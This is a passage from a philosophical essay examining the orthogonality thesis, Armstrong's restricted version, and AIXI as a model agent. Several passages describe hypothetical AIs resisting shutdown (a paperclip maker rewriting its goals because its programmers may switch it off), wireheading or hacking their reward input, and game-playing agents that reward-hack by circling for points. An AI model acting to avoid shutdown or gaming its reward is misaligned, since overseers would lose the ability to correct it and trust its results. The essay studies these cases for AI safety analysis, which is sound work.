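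A highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, in which case the first two premises would not apply to it. Bostrom adds that the thesis would be true if someone could construct such a system to pursue "any given final goal".

This reply adds the least of the three. In a 2012 post, Danaher criticises it as little more than a restatement of the thesis, and he has a point, because the critic is asking whether such a system could have any given final goal. The reply does show that an argument about beliefs might not cover every intelligent system. But it fits badly with Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, because a prediction that rain will fall tomorrow is at least very like a belief that it will. In 2014 Danaher still found it hard to imagine an AI without anything like beliefs or desires, though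 he guessed that one was possible.

### Moral facts that motivate whoever understands them

Bostrom also responds to a moral realist version of the objection. It assumes that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that nobody can fully comprehend them without being motivated to act on them. He argues that the thesis could still be true, because an agent might be impeccable at planning but lack some other faculty that is part of full rationality or necessary for fully comprehending the moral facts. He again denies that intelligence is enough to produce the motivating beliefs.

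Bostrom's machine could be highly capable yet lack moral understanding, much as an engineer deaf from birth might design excellent concert halls and predict precisely how they will carry sound without knowing what music sounds like. The weakest part of this comparison is its assumption that moral understanding resembles hearing. A follower of Kant would say that moral understanding comes from reason itself, so an agent that could reason well enough to outplan humanity would have whatever it needs to understand morality. Bostrom gives no argument against this. He also has to accept that his superintelligence is worse than some humans at understanding morality. He allows for such gaps in a parenthesis, writing that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational, even instrumentally, in every domain.

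A more recent reply, in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), does not require the agent to lack a faculty. Dung considers moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive to act on it. The standard objection is the amoralist, someone who might give excellent moral advice and write fine papers on ethics but feels no inclination to act accordingly. Most internalists allow that such people could exist but deny that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong. These internalists think the amoralist uses the word "wrong" without quite meaning it, or does not fully possess the concept.

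Dung concludes that internalism would not prevent a superintelligence from saying that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips. It would imply only that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement, which he says "is not comforting". The machine could still be as good as any philosopher at working out which acts people ought to avoid. His reply works against internalists who are making a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, but not against someone who believes that understanding morality causes an agent to care about it. That person is making a psychological prediction, and would have to show that it holds for every possible mind.

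Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maker might be neither. The objection also needs several controversial views to be true at once. According to Dung, 65% of the specialists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. At most 41% can have favoured both, and Dung thinks the share was probably lower because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

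In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the full combination of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He is sceptical, but he accepts that if all three conditions hold, a superintelligent paperclip maker can be expected to give up paperclips. The third condition has to be this strong because an agent with only a weak moral motive could still have an overriding desire for something else.

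### Is the thesis true by definition?

If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, the thesis may seem to be true by definition rather than a discovery about minds. Danaher's complaint about a "definitional game" is a version of this objection.

But defining intelligence without mentioning any particular goal, as Bostrom does, does not show that a mind could be highly intelligent whatever its goals. It could still turn out that only minds with certain goals can become very good at planning. Similarly, we can define skill at rock climbing without mentioning whether the climber likes heights, but whether someone terrified of heights could become a great climber depends on how people learn to climb.

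The thesis could therefore be false even on the thin definition. Dung says that to undermine it, someone would have to show that an agent needs specific final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI safety, says the thesis should be true in practice and not because of a clever definition. According to the article, if a machine with any goal other than kindness to all sapient life had special difficulty working out how to keep that goal, or how to build a successor that shared it, that would contradict what people intuitively mean by the thesis, even if the machine was still good at finding ways to make paperclips.

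The charge is more damaging to some defences of the thesis. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maker could not notice that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only that of making paperclips until it found something worthier. If he can redescribe every change of goal like this, nothing could count as a paperclip maker changing its mind. He later admitted that his answer had "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumed that stable final goals are possible, which was part of what he was defending.

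The thin definition of intelligence may also cause trouble for anyone who uses the thesis to argue that intelligent machines are dangerous. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. But they think a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess machine that starts thinking about its electricity supply is also thinking beyond the game, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would not go on to consider whether winning is worthwhile.

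Häggström replies that the paperclip maker might well wonder about its goal, but that, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument, it would judge any new goal by its current one. He gives an example in which this leads it to change its goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find. If the paperclip maker adopts the captor's goal, however, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. After reflecting on its final goal, the paperclip maker rewrites itself to adopt the new one, because doing so will result in more paperclips.

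Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that people who worry about AI seem to assume a machine cannot have, such as that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström points out that a machine may be able to consider a thought without being able to conclude that it is true. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at the board game Go, a machine that cares only about Go will correctly judge the thought about killing humans to be false. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that the thought is true but question why it should matter to an agent whose goal is to win at Go.

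This answers the charge that the machine must be missing something obvious, but only if an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it. Häggström states this condition, which brings the argument back to moral realism. Agreeing to use "intelligence" in the broad sense would not settle whether a mind that could think about ethics would care about it.

Bostrom's own reason for the thin definition is that it is the most useful for predicting what a system will do. If you know that a strong chess program aims at checkmate and is good at achieving it, you can predict that you will lose to it, whether or not checkmate is worth wanting. He warns that asking whether an agent is rational or justified should not make us overlook systems that fail those tests but are still "very powerful".

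Bostrom also describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers can give it a stable goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and to do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. If it is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit that human's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Instrumental convergence offers some clues even when nobody knows the final goal. Each prediction requires estimating how good the system is at reaching its goals, but not judging whether those goals are reasonable.

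This is a good reason to ask about thin intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that the thesis is true of it. If high skill at planning did bring good goals with it, anyone trying to predict how machines will behave would need to know that too.

### Compatibility and evidence

Bostrom mostly replies that the thesis could still be true even if Hume's theory is false or moral realism is true. Someone who holds either of those views can therefore consistently believe the thesis, but the replies do not give that person a reason to believe it.

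The replies make the thesis harder to refute. A critic has to show that high intelligence brings the relevant beliefs, that those beliefs motivate, and that this motivation outweighs any others, and all of this must hold for nearly all possible minds, not only human ones. Danaher noticed this strategy in 2012. In his reconstruction, the argument depends entirely on the premise that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal, and Bostrom offers no formal defence of that premise. He answers counterarguments instead, presumably in the hope that the premise will look more plausible if it survives them. How much more plausible it becomes depends on whether these were the best counterarguments available.

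The paper does contain two hints of a positive argument. Bostrom says that intelligent search for the best plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". This is almost trivially true of a machine with a separate utility function. Armstrong's draft gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that works with any utility function. But no computer could run AIXI, and the example leaves open whether every kind of mind that someone could build would also work with any goal.

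The other hint is that one can "easily conceive" of an AI that wants only to count sand. In a 2014 post, Danaher likewise appeals to our ability to imagine a machine with a trivial goal and an exceptional ability to use the world's resources. This is some evidence that the idea contains no obvious contradiction, but it is weak, because people can also imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, which does not exist. A contradiction may only become apparent after a lot of work.

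Danaher suggests a different positive argument, based on nihilism. If nothing is really worth doing, and intelligent agents tend to realise this, then no goal is more rational than any other and a highly intelligent agent could have any goal. He does not claim that nihilism is true. He also notes that an agent that accepted it might have no final goals at all, so the argument would support only "a kind of" orthogonality thesis.

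Dung looks for support in how engineers train machines. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and they can train it on almost any reward, including silly ones. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Bostrom's paper lacks this kind of evidence from existing systems. Dung leaves open whether the evidence extends to machines that can solve a wide range of real problems. In his summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, he describes most of his argument as negative too, directed against objections to the thesis.

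By 2014, Danaher had some sympathy with a version of the argument from motivating beliefs. But he thought its truth was so uncertain, and the possible harm from superintelligence so great, that people should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. This is a reason to take precautions even for someone who thinks the thesis is probably false, so it isn't evidence that the thesis is true.

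Bostrom is at first equally cautious, concluding that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility and scientific curiosity. His replies to the objections are enough to justify that conclusion. But he also says that it is "no less possible" to build a superintelligence that values nothing except calculating the decimals of pi than to build one that values human welfare. To establish this, he would have needed a positive argument that such a machine is possible, which Armstrong set out to provide.

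## Which goals and which minds were excluded

Bostrom mentioned three exceptions just before stating his version of the thesis. He called them "weak constraints", hedged each one with "might" or "may", and did not want them to obscure "the main idea". Armstrong later used an overlapping list to narrow the thesis itself before arguing for it. He required that a goal be "of feasible complexity" and that it not "refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence".

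### Complex goals in simple minds

Bostrom's first exception is that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would need a lot of memory. For example, a machine with only 10 bits in which to store its goal could distinguish at most 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 goals.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible goals. Twenty bits are enough for over a million goals, and 300 bits for more goals than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the machine must also store what each setting means. If setting 7 stands for "enforce French tax law", the machine must store French tax law, which takes far more than 10 bits.

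But a system can have a large memory without being intelligent. A hard disk can hold all of French tax law, but it can't plan, and the law doesn't affect what the disk does. Bostrom's second exception covers this case. He says that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes", which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence.

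Bostrom does not say how much a goal has to affect an agent's behavior for the agent to count as having it. A program might consult the tax code whenever it has two options and pick the more lawful one 51% of the time. If that is enough for it to have the goal of following the tax code, quite stupid systems can have complex goals, and the two exceptions exclude very little. If an agent has to apply its goal competently, the exceptions exclude more, but then being intelligent is part of having a complex goal.

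Armstrong defends the thesis only for high intelligence, on the grounds that one can always make an agent stupider. But repeatedly reducing the abilities of a machine that enforces tax law may leave it unable to apply the law at all, and it will then have lost its goal too. His argument therefore extends to lower levels of intelligence only if Bostrom's first two exceptions still apply there.

### Short goals that point to something complex

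"Do what Alice wants" is 19 characters long, although a full description of what Alice wants might fill a library. A machine with this goal stores a reference to Alice's wants instead of the full description. The 2003 example of a superintelligence that serves one particular person has the same form, as does a case Armstrong mentions in passing, in which someone held at gunpoint does whatever the gunman orders.

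A goal of this kind avoids the storage limit but requires other abilities. The machine has to distinguish Alice from anyone else using her account. It has to infer what she wants from what she says and does, even when she says the wrong thing, and decide what to do when her wishes conflict or change. It also has to predict which action will satisfy them.

A lift can do none of this. If Alice wants the fourth floor but presses 3 by mistake, the lift takes her to the third. At most, it has the goal of going to the floor whose button was pressed. Engraving "do what Alice wants" on its control panel would not change that, because the words would not affect where it goes. A very simple machine therefore still cannot have the goal of doing what Alice wants, but now because of Bostrom's second exception rather than his first.

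A highly intelligent machine gains more from the pointer, since it can study Alice when it needs to instead of storing every answer in advance. It must still connect the name with the right person. Armstrong notes that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a machine refer to things outside it, but he sets this aside.

### Goals too complex for anyone

Armstrong's thesis covers only highly intelligent agents, so he does not need an exception for simple minds. He excludes goals that would cripple even a very capable agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years each time it checks what the goal is.

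Storing a goal and checking it are separate problems. An agent could leave the description on the five planets and consult it when necessary, but that might take too long. A goal can also be short to describe but hopeless to check. Arbital's example is the goal of making SHA512 return zero for the quantum state of the whole universe as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that turns any piece of data into a 512-bit number in a way that is practically impossible to steer, so nobody would know how to begin pursuing this goal.

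Arbital uses the example to explain its claim that "goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals". People could not achieve this goal either, even if aliens offered to pay them. The difficulty is in the task, so it does not show that an intelligent agent could not want to do it.

Armstrong says that an agent whose goal takes twenty years to check could not function "on any reasonable scale", but what is reasonable depends on how quickly the agent's surroundings change and whether it has faster rivals. An agent rearranging a galaxy over millions of years could check its goal once every thousand years and spend only 2% of its time doing so.

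Human values are complicated too, but they fit into human brains, so this exception gives no reason to think a superintelligence could not have them.

### Goals about the agent's own intelligence

Bostrom's third exception is a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid", which might not stay intelligent for long. He applies this only to minds that can modify themselves. A mind that had no access to its own workings, and nobody to help it, could stay intelligent despite the desire. The desire also has to be urgent, because a mind that wanted to be stupid and undisturbed for a thousand years would first need its intelligence to build something that would protect it.

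Armstrong excludes goals that refer directly to the agent's intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient!" (in his draft, "I want to be an idiot!"). He also excludes indirect references, such as "I want to impress people who want me to be much less efficient!" An agent with this second goal wants admiration and would become less efficient only to get it. It might keep its intelligence and pretend to have lost it, unless its audience could tell.

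The indirect cases are hard to separate from ordinary goals. Armstrong's condition seems to allow "Impress the neighbours" because it does not mention intelligence, but if the neighbours dislike clever machines, it may have the same effect as a goal he excludes. "Do what Alice wants" has the same problem if Alice wants a stupid machine, but not if she changes her mind, even though the wording of the goal stays the same.

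Armstrong's condition also rules out some goals that are compatible with high intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be as intelligent as possible has a goal that refers to its own intelligence, but nobody would expect this goal to make it stupid.

Other agents might give up intelligence without having any final goal about it. Bostrom points out that intelligence has drawbacks, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He adds that an agent may have a final goal of not knowing certain facts. Someone who has recorded a football match may not want to hear the score, which doesn't harm their intelligence, but wanting to know no arithmetic would be more damaging. Armstrong does not say whether goals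 about knowledge count as goals about intelligence.

### The Gödel example

Armstrong's oddest exception is an agent that wants to prove the "Gödel statement" of a more intelligent version of itself. He does not explain the example, which depends on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that if a system of rules for proving statements about arithmetic is consistent and powerful enough, there is a true statement in its own language that it cannot prove.

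Roughly, this statement is "This system cannot prove this statement." If the system proved it, the statement would be false. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove it, which makes the statement true. A stronger system may be able to prove it, but that system has a Gödel statement of its own.

Suppose that an agent reasons like one of these systems, and that a more intelligent version of it could prove everything it can prove and more. The more intelligent version cannot prove its own Gödel statement, so the present version cannot prove that statement either. If the agent becomes more intelligent, its goal then refers to a still more intelligent version with a new Gödel statement, so the agent cannot achieve the goal however intelligent it becomes.

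Armstrong calls such motivations "mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence". He probably means that the goal itself changes when the agent's intelligence does. Two agents of different intelligence could describe their goal in the same words but be trying to prove different statements. If the goal named one particular statement, agents at many levels of intelligence could try to prove it. Armstrong can't just mean that the agent will always fail, because he accepts other goals that nobody can achieve.

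On this explanation, the example is a special case of a goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, which would explain why Armstrong's thesis has no separate condition for it. It also assumes that the agent reasons by a fixed and consistent set of rules, which may not be true of human beings or neural networks. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström later examined self-referential contradictions as one of four possible weaknesses.

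### Impossible goals

In a footnote, Armstrong says that an agent can have even a logically impossible goal, such as disproving modus ponens within classical logic. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer "the street is wet" from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining". He says an intelligent agent would quickly realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

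This is compatible with his claim that the thesis "taken literally, is false". His exceptions concern whether an agent can be intelligent while having a certain goal, not whether it can achieve that goal. For example, mathematicians tried for centuries to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Wanting to do this did not make them unintelligent, although a proof in 1882 showed that the construction was impossible.

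The case is harder if the agent knows that its goal is impossible. Arbital's example is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Suppose an agent gives success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, and is certain that it will fail. Every action then has an expected utility of 0, so the goal gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. On Bostrom's second exception, it is doubtful that the agent still has this goal, because the goal no longer affects its decisions. The agent that wants to disprove modus ponens can still act on its goal for as long as it thinks it might succeed.

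Another difficulty is that Armstrong tests for goals by looking at the outcomes an agent reaches, and an agent with an impossible goal never reaches the outcome it wants. To accept impossible goals, he has to judge agents by what they try to do.

### Agents that cannot exist and agents that would not last

Suppose a superintelligence whose only goal is to be stupid wrecks its own mind within five minutes of being switched on. Until then, it is still an example of a possible combination of intelligence and goal, as is a paperclip maker that later changes its goal.

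Armstrong partly concedes this. He says one could argue that an agent with this wish might start at any level of intelligence, though it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. His doubt is reasonable for agents that have to improve themselves over time, but weaker if designers can build an agent that is intelligent from the start, or if an intelligent agent can acquire the wish later, as an unhappy genius might.

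Armstrong hardly needs to exclude the desire to be stupid once he has limited his own version to "possible states", since an intelligent agent could have that desire, at least briefly. His claim that the orthogonality thesis is literally false is fair to the first sentence of Bostrom's statement, but not to the second, which is qualified by "more or less".

The table shows which agents each exception removes, and whether they could not exist or would not last.

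| Exception | Agents it removes | Kind of exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom: complex motivations need memory | Unintelligent agents with complex goals | Could not exist |
| Bostrom: a goal must be integrated with decisions | Mainly unintelligent agents with complex goals | Could not exist |
| Bostrom: an urgent desire to be stupid | Intelligent agents that can modify themselves | Would not last |
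| Armstrong: goals about the agent's own intelligence | Some highly intelligent agents | Mostly would not last |
| Armstrong: the Gödel statement of a more intelligent self | Agents that keep this goal as their intelligence changes | The goal itself would change |
| Armstrong: goals too complex to store or check | Highly intelligent agents with extremely complex goals | Could not function, so could not exist as intelligent agents |

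Bostrom's first two exceptions mainly affect one corner of his graph, where intelligence is low and goals are complex, so they don't weaken the worry about a highly intelligent paperclip maker. Armstrong's exceptions do exclude some highly intelligent agents, but only those with peculiar goals, which don't include making paperclips.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* treats the superintelligence that wants to be stupid as a counterexample, and adds cases in which an agent changes its final goal. In one, a paperclip maker with roughly human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, because the machine would have no reason to keep it once safe. So the machine rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make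 more paperclips that way.

According to the paper, how much an agent changes its goal depends on the competition. An agent far more powerful than any other has no need to change its goal, one with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes, and one among many equals struggling to survive will abandon almost all of its original goal.

The paper acknowledges that these cases could be seen as exceptions to agents' tendency to preserve their goals. It counts them against the orthogonality thesis because the agent's choice to change usually depends on how intelligent it is. But it does not dispute that an intelligent machine could have the goal of making paperclips, and at every stage of the story the machine has a combination of intelligence and goals that the thesis allows. Bostrom had already described agents that change their goals so that others will trust them, or delete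 part of a goal because it isn't worth the resources needed to store it. He treated both as limits on goal preservation, which is correct if the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals an agent can have at a given moment.

A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that opponents of the thesis could rely on a weaker claim, that systems with the wrong goals are "value-unstable" and that any small drift will soon carry them to the right ones. If so, superintelligent paperclip makers could exist, but nobody would create a lasting one by accident. Showing that a superintelligence could have a particular goal does not establish that the goal would last, which still matters to anyone who has to live with the system.

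### Are the constraints really weak?

Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) objected in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (May 2012) that at least two of Bostrom's three "weak" constraints are strong. On the first, he argued that if a simple agent cannot have a complex purpose, then innumerable purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity. He was not sure that he understood the second. He thought the third should cover every purpose that undermines itself, including through the agent's environment, and that these purposes are also innumerable.

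Cannon is right about the number of goals that the first constraint excludes for a particular agent. The machine with 10 bits can have at most 1,024 goals. But the constraint looks much weaker if we pick a goal and ask which agents can have it. Enforcing French tax law is too complex a goal for machines below some level of ability, but the constraint doesn't rule it out for any machine above that level. This second comparison matters more because people mostly use the thesis to think about very intelligent machines.

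*The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2015) later proposed much the same view, that simple minds can have only simple goals, while complex minds can have simple or complex ones. Cannon adds that a complex mind may be unable to have some simpler goals, as a human may be unable to have some of a butterfly's. This does not count against Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that some possible agent of human complexity, not necessarily a human, could have the butterfly's goals.

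When extended to the environment, the third constraint covers many more agents that would not last. An agent that wants to destroy the planet it depends on may not survive if it succeeds, but it can be highly intelligent until then. So Cannon has found a strong constraint on which goals agents can keep pursuing, but it doesn't settle which goals they can have.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) says that the thesis's qualifications, "strictly speaking", seem to defeat Bostrom's basic point, but it finds a great deal of value in a slightly modified version. By then, Bostrom had stopped calling the constraints "weak" in his book.

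The commenter on Armstrong's draft found even more goals to exclude. If a goal is any ranking of possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals (too many to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one), so no language can express more than a tiny fraction of them. The commenter proposed an "Upscalability thesis" instead: if an agent with some goal is possible, then a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This allows for the limits on simple minds without listing them or counting the goals they exclude, but a defender of the thesis would still have to address the case of an agent that wants to be stupid.

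## Armstrong's argument that such agents can exist

Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", apart from goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It differs from Bostrom's statement in two other ways.

Bostrom wrote that agents can "freely vary", which might suggest that a single agent could become more intelligent without its goals changing. Armstrong drops this idea, which he thinks would be hard even to define, and asks only which agents are possible. He also limits the thesis to high intelligence, since one can always make an agent stupider.

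To defend this version, he needs a recipe that turns almost any permitted goal into a highly intelligent agent.

### Setting moral realism aside

Armstrong admits that the thesis is related to moral realism, but he leaves out that literature because he considers his question mainly empirical. He also hopes that studying machines will inform the philosophical dispute. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

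Armstrong's draft never mentions moral realism by name. In the comments, he gave a more tactical reason for leaving it out: philosophers get defensive when someone attacks moral realism. He hoped that a realist would finish the paper still believing that all rational beings are moral, but now worried that an AI might be efficient without being rational.

But the restricted thesis still conflicts with some forms of moral realism. A realist who is confident that high intelligence brings moral knowledge, and that this knowledge compels an agent to act on it, can conclude that Armstrong's argument contains a mistake, even without knowing where it is. The word "empirical" also fits only part of his paper. What people could build is partly an empirical question, but he uses mathematics and thought experiments to argue that such agents are possible at all.

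### The recipe

Armstrong's main recipe is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe how it works. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. It does not know what its environment is like, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and combines their predictions:

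ξ(e | a) = Σ 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> × ν(e | a)

Here a is a sequence of actions, e is a sequence of observations and rewards, and ν is a possible environment. ν(e | a) is the probability of e in ν if the agent takes those actions, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 12-bit program gets a quarter of that. As AIXI gains experience, environments that gave a low probability to the observations and rewards it received count for less.

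AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to rewards in the distant future. Suppose only two environments remain, both fit the observations so far equally well, and only the next reward matters. In the 10-bit environment, pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing the right button gives nothing. In the 12-bit environment, the right button gives 1 and the left button nothing. The simpler environment has 80% of the remaining weight, so AIXI presses the left button, which has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the right button.

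AIXI follows this procedure whatever the reward is for. An engineer could connect the reward input to a device that counts paperclips or to one that counts trees. Armstrong argues that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal like this, and that AIXI is in theory the best agent at maximising such signals.

He also gives an example that does not use AIXI. A supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent understanding of physics, works out what will happen and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. Together they have the agent's goal and the supercomputer's intelligence. Armstrong compares the supercomputer to Pierre-Simon Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that could calculate the entire future. He concludes that "in the extreme theoretical case" the orthogonality thesis "seems true."

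### Rewards and the things they measure

Some goals can't be measured. Someone might want an old friend to flourish after the two have lost touch forever, or want there to be diamonds in galaxies whose light will never reach us. No device near the agent could detect whether such a goal had been achieved, so nobody could turn it into a reward signal. The restricted thesis also covers these goals, so the AIXI argument supports only part of it.

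Even for measurable goals, wanting a high reward is different from wanting what the reward measures. One commenter on Armstrong's draft called the passage about AIXI "False", arguing that AIXI can only maximise something about its own sensory input. The post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* predicts that AIXI would hack its input if it could, which is the wireheading problem that Dmytry had raised.

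The problem is serious for a thesis about final goals. An AIXI rewarded according to a paperclip counter and one rewarded according to a tree counter have the same final goal, which is to receive a high reward. They differ only in their instrumental goals of making paperclips or planting trees. Replacing the reward with some other feature of the input, such as the amount of blue in a camera image, would give AIXI a different final goal, but that goal would still be about its input.

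It is hard to give AIXI a goal about real paperclips because its hypotheses are programs that predict its input, and these programs can represent the world in different ways. One might track particles, while another might treat whole objects as basic, so no single rule for counting paperclips would work for all of them. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes an earlier attempt at improving this by assigning a utility to the agent's whole history of actions and observations. This allows more goals, but two worlds that produce the same history still get the same utility, even if only one contains any paperclips.

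Arbital accepts that AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, could not easily be given the goal of creating diamonds, but it points out that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require every design to work with every goal. This defends the thesis, but not an argument that uses AIXI as its example.

Laplace's demon is a better example in this respect. It predicts the world itself, so in principle it could count the paperclips in each possible future, if someone could specify which arrangements of matter are paperclips. But the story starts with an obedient agent that already has the right goal. It shows that such an agent could act very intelligently with enough good advice. A critic might accept this and still doubt that a single mind could have both the goal and the intelligence.

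### AIXI and the choice of language

AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. (Formally, it depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.) The choice of language has little effect on prediction, because changing it changes the length of the shortest programs by at most a constant, which limits how many extra mistakes a predictor can make.

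Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the right answer even when it guesses wrong, but an agent learns only about the actions it takes. If its initial weights lead it to avoid an action, it may never discover that the weights were misleading.

They prove this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, they choose a language that gives a very high weight to the hypothesis that everything is normal until the agent presses the right button, after which it never gets any reward again. As long as AIXI presses the left button, its experience will never count against this hypothesis. If the hypothesis has 99% of the weight, pressing the right button can be worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI will keep pressing the left button as long as it expects more than that from the left button.

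With a bad enough language, AIXI can do worse than an agent that acts at random. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, it earns a reward for every binary digit it predicts correctly, but sticks to a policy that gets only one in three right. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in some environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when one considers all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because how well it does depends on the language.

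These results undermine Armstrong's claim that AIXI is more successful than any other agent "up to a finite constant". Choosing a more natural language would help, but nobody knows how to identify one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring a short translation to or from some reference language, but notes that someone would then have to choose the reference language.

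A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best still available to it, whatever the language. But it has to try things it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous, and the best performance still available may be poor if the agent has fallen into a trap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were real.

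*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* tries to refute the thesis partly by appealing to AIXI's dependence on the language. It treats the language as a form of embodiment and argues that intelligence is inseparable from embodiment. Even if this is right, it does not follow that intelligence depends on the agent's goal, because a dogmatic prior can make an AIXI with a paperclip counter as stupid as one with a tree counter. Refuting the thesis this way would require finding goals for which every language gives bad results, and Leike and Hutter's proofs give no reason to expect that such goals exist. The proofs do show that following AIXI's formula is not enough to make an agent intelligent, so Armstrong would need a further argument that a good language exists for each goal.

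Leike and Hutter also discuss a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg. It scores a policy by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to get as little reward as possible, plans just as well as AIXI but has the lowest possible score. On this measure, an agent that wants to avoid reward could not be highly intelligent, and the thesis would fail for a trivial reason. Armstrong avoids this by asking how well an agent achieves its own goals, which makes AIXI and its twin equally intelligent.

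### From an impossible agent to a physical one

No computer could run AIXI, even with unlimited time. Armstrong mentions computable agents that approximate its efficiency, such as AIXItl and the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. He accepts that these agents would need enormous amounts of computing power. A commenter on the draft doubted that AIXItl or the Gödel machine would be intelligent even with unlimited resources, because of unsolved problems such as wireheading and a machine's difficulty in reasoning about its own proofs.

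A computable agent may still be physically impossible, as a theorem in Leike and Hutter's paper illustrates. For any version of AIXI, there is a computable policy that does almost as well. It looks up AIXI's action in a table that covers every history up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly count. But if each cycle has ten possible combinations of observation and reward, there are 10<sup>100</sup> histories after 100 cycles, far more than the 10<sup>80</sup> or so atoms in the observable universe.

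Armstrong therefore imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, designing and training an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the super-agent's goals. The super-agent would make this AI as effective as physics allows. Armstrong says the designer doesn't have to be possible, because if it can succeed in the thought experiment, the AI it produces can exist in our world.

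This has an advantage over trying to build a smaller AIXI. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* explains that AIXI assumes a barrier between itself and its environment, which only actions and sensory input can cross. But a computer running an approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, and overheating could change its reasoning without sending it any input. The super-agent could choose a completely different design that accounted for this.

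However, even a perfect designer can only find a design that exists. A perfect chess player would find a forced win for White from the opening position if there was one, but imagining this player does not tell us whether there is. Similarly, someone who denies that an efficient physical agent could have goal G will say that the super-agent must fail. Armstrong validly infers the AI's existence from the super-agent's success, but gives no separate reason to think that the super-agent would succeed.

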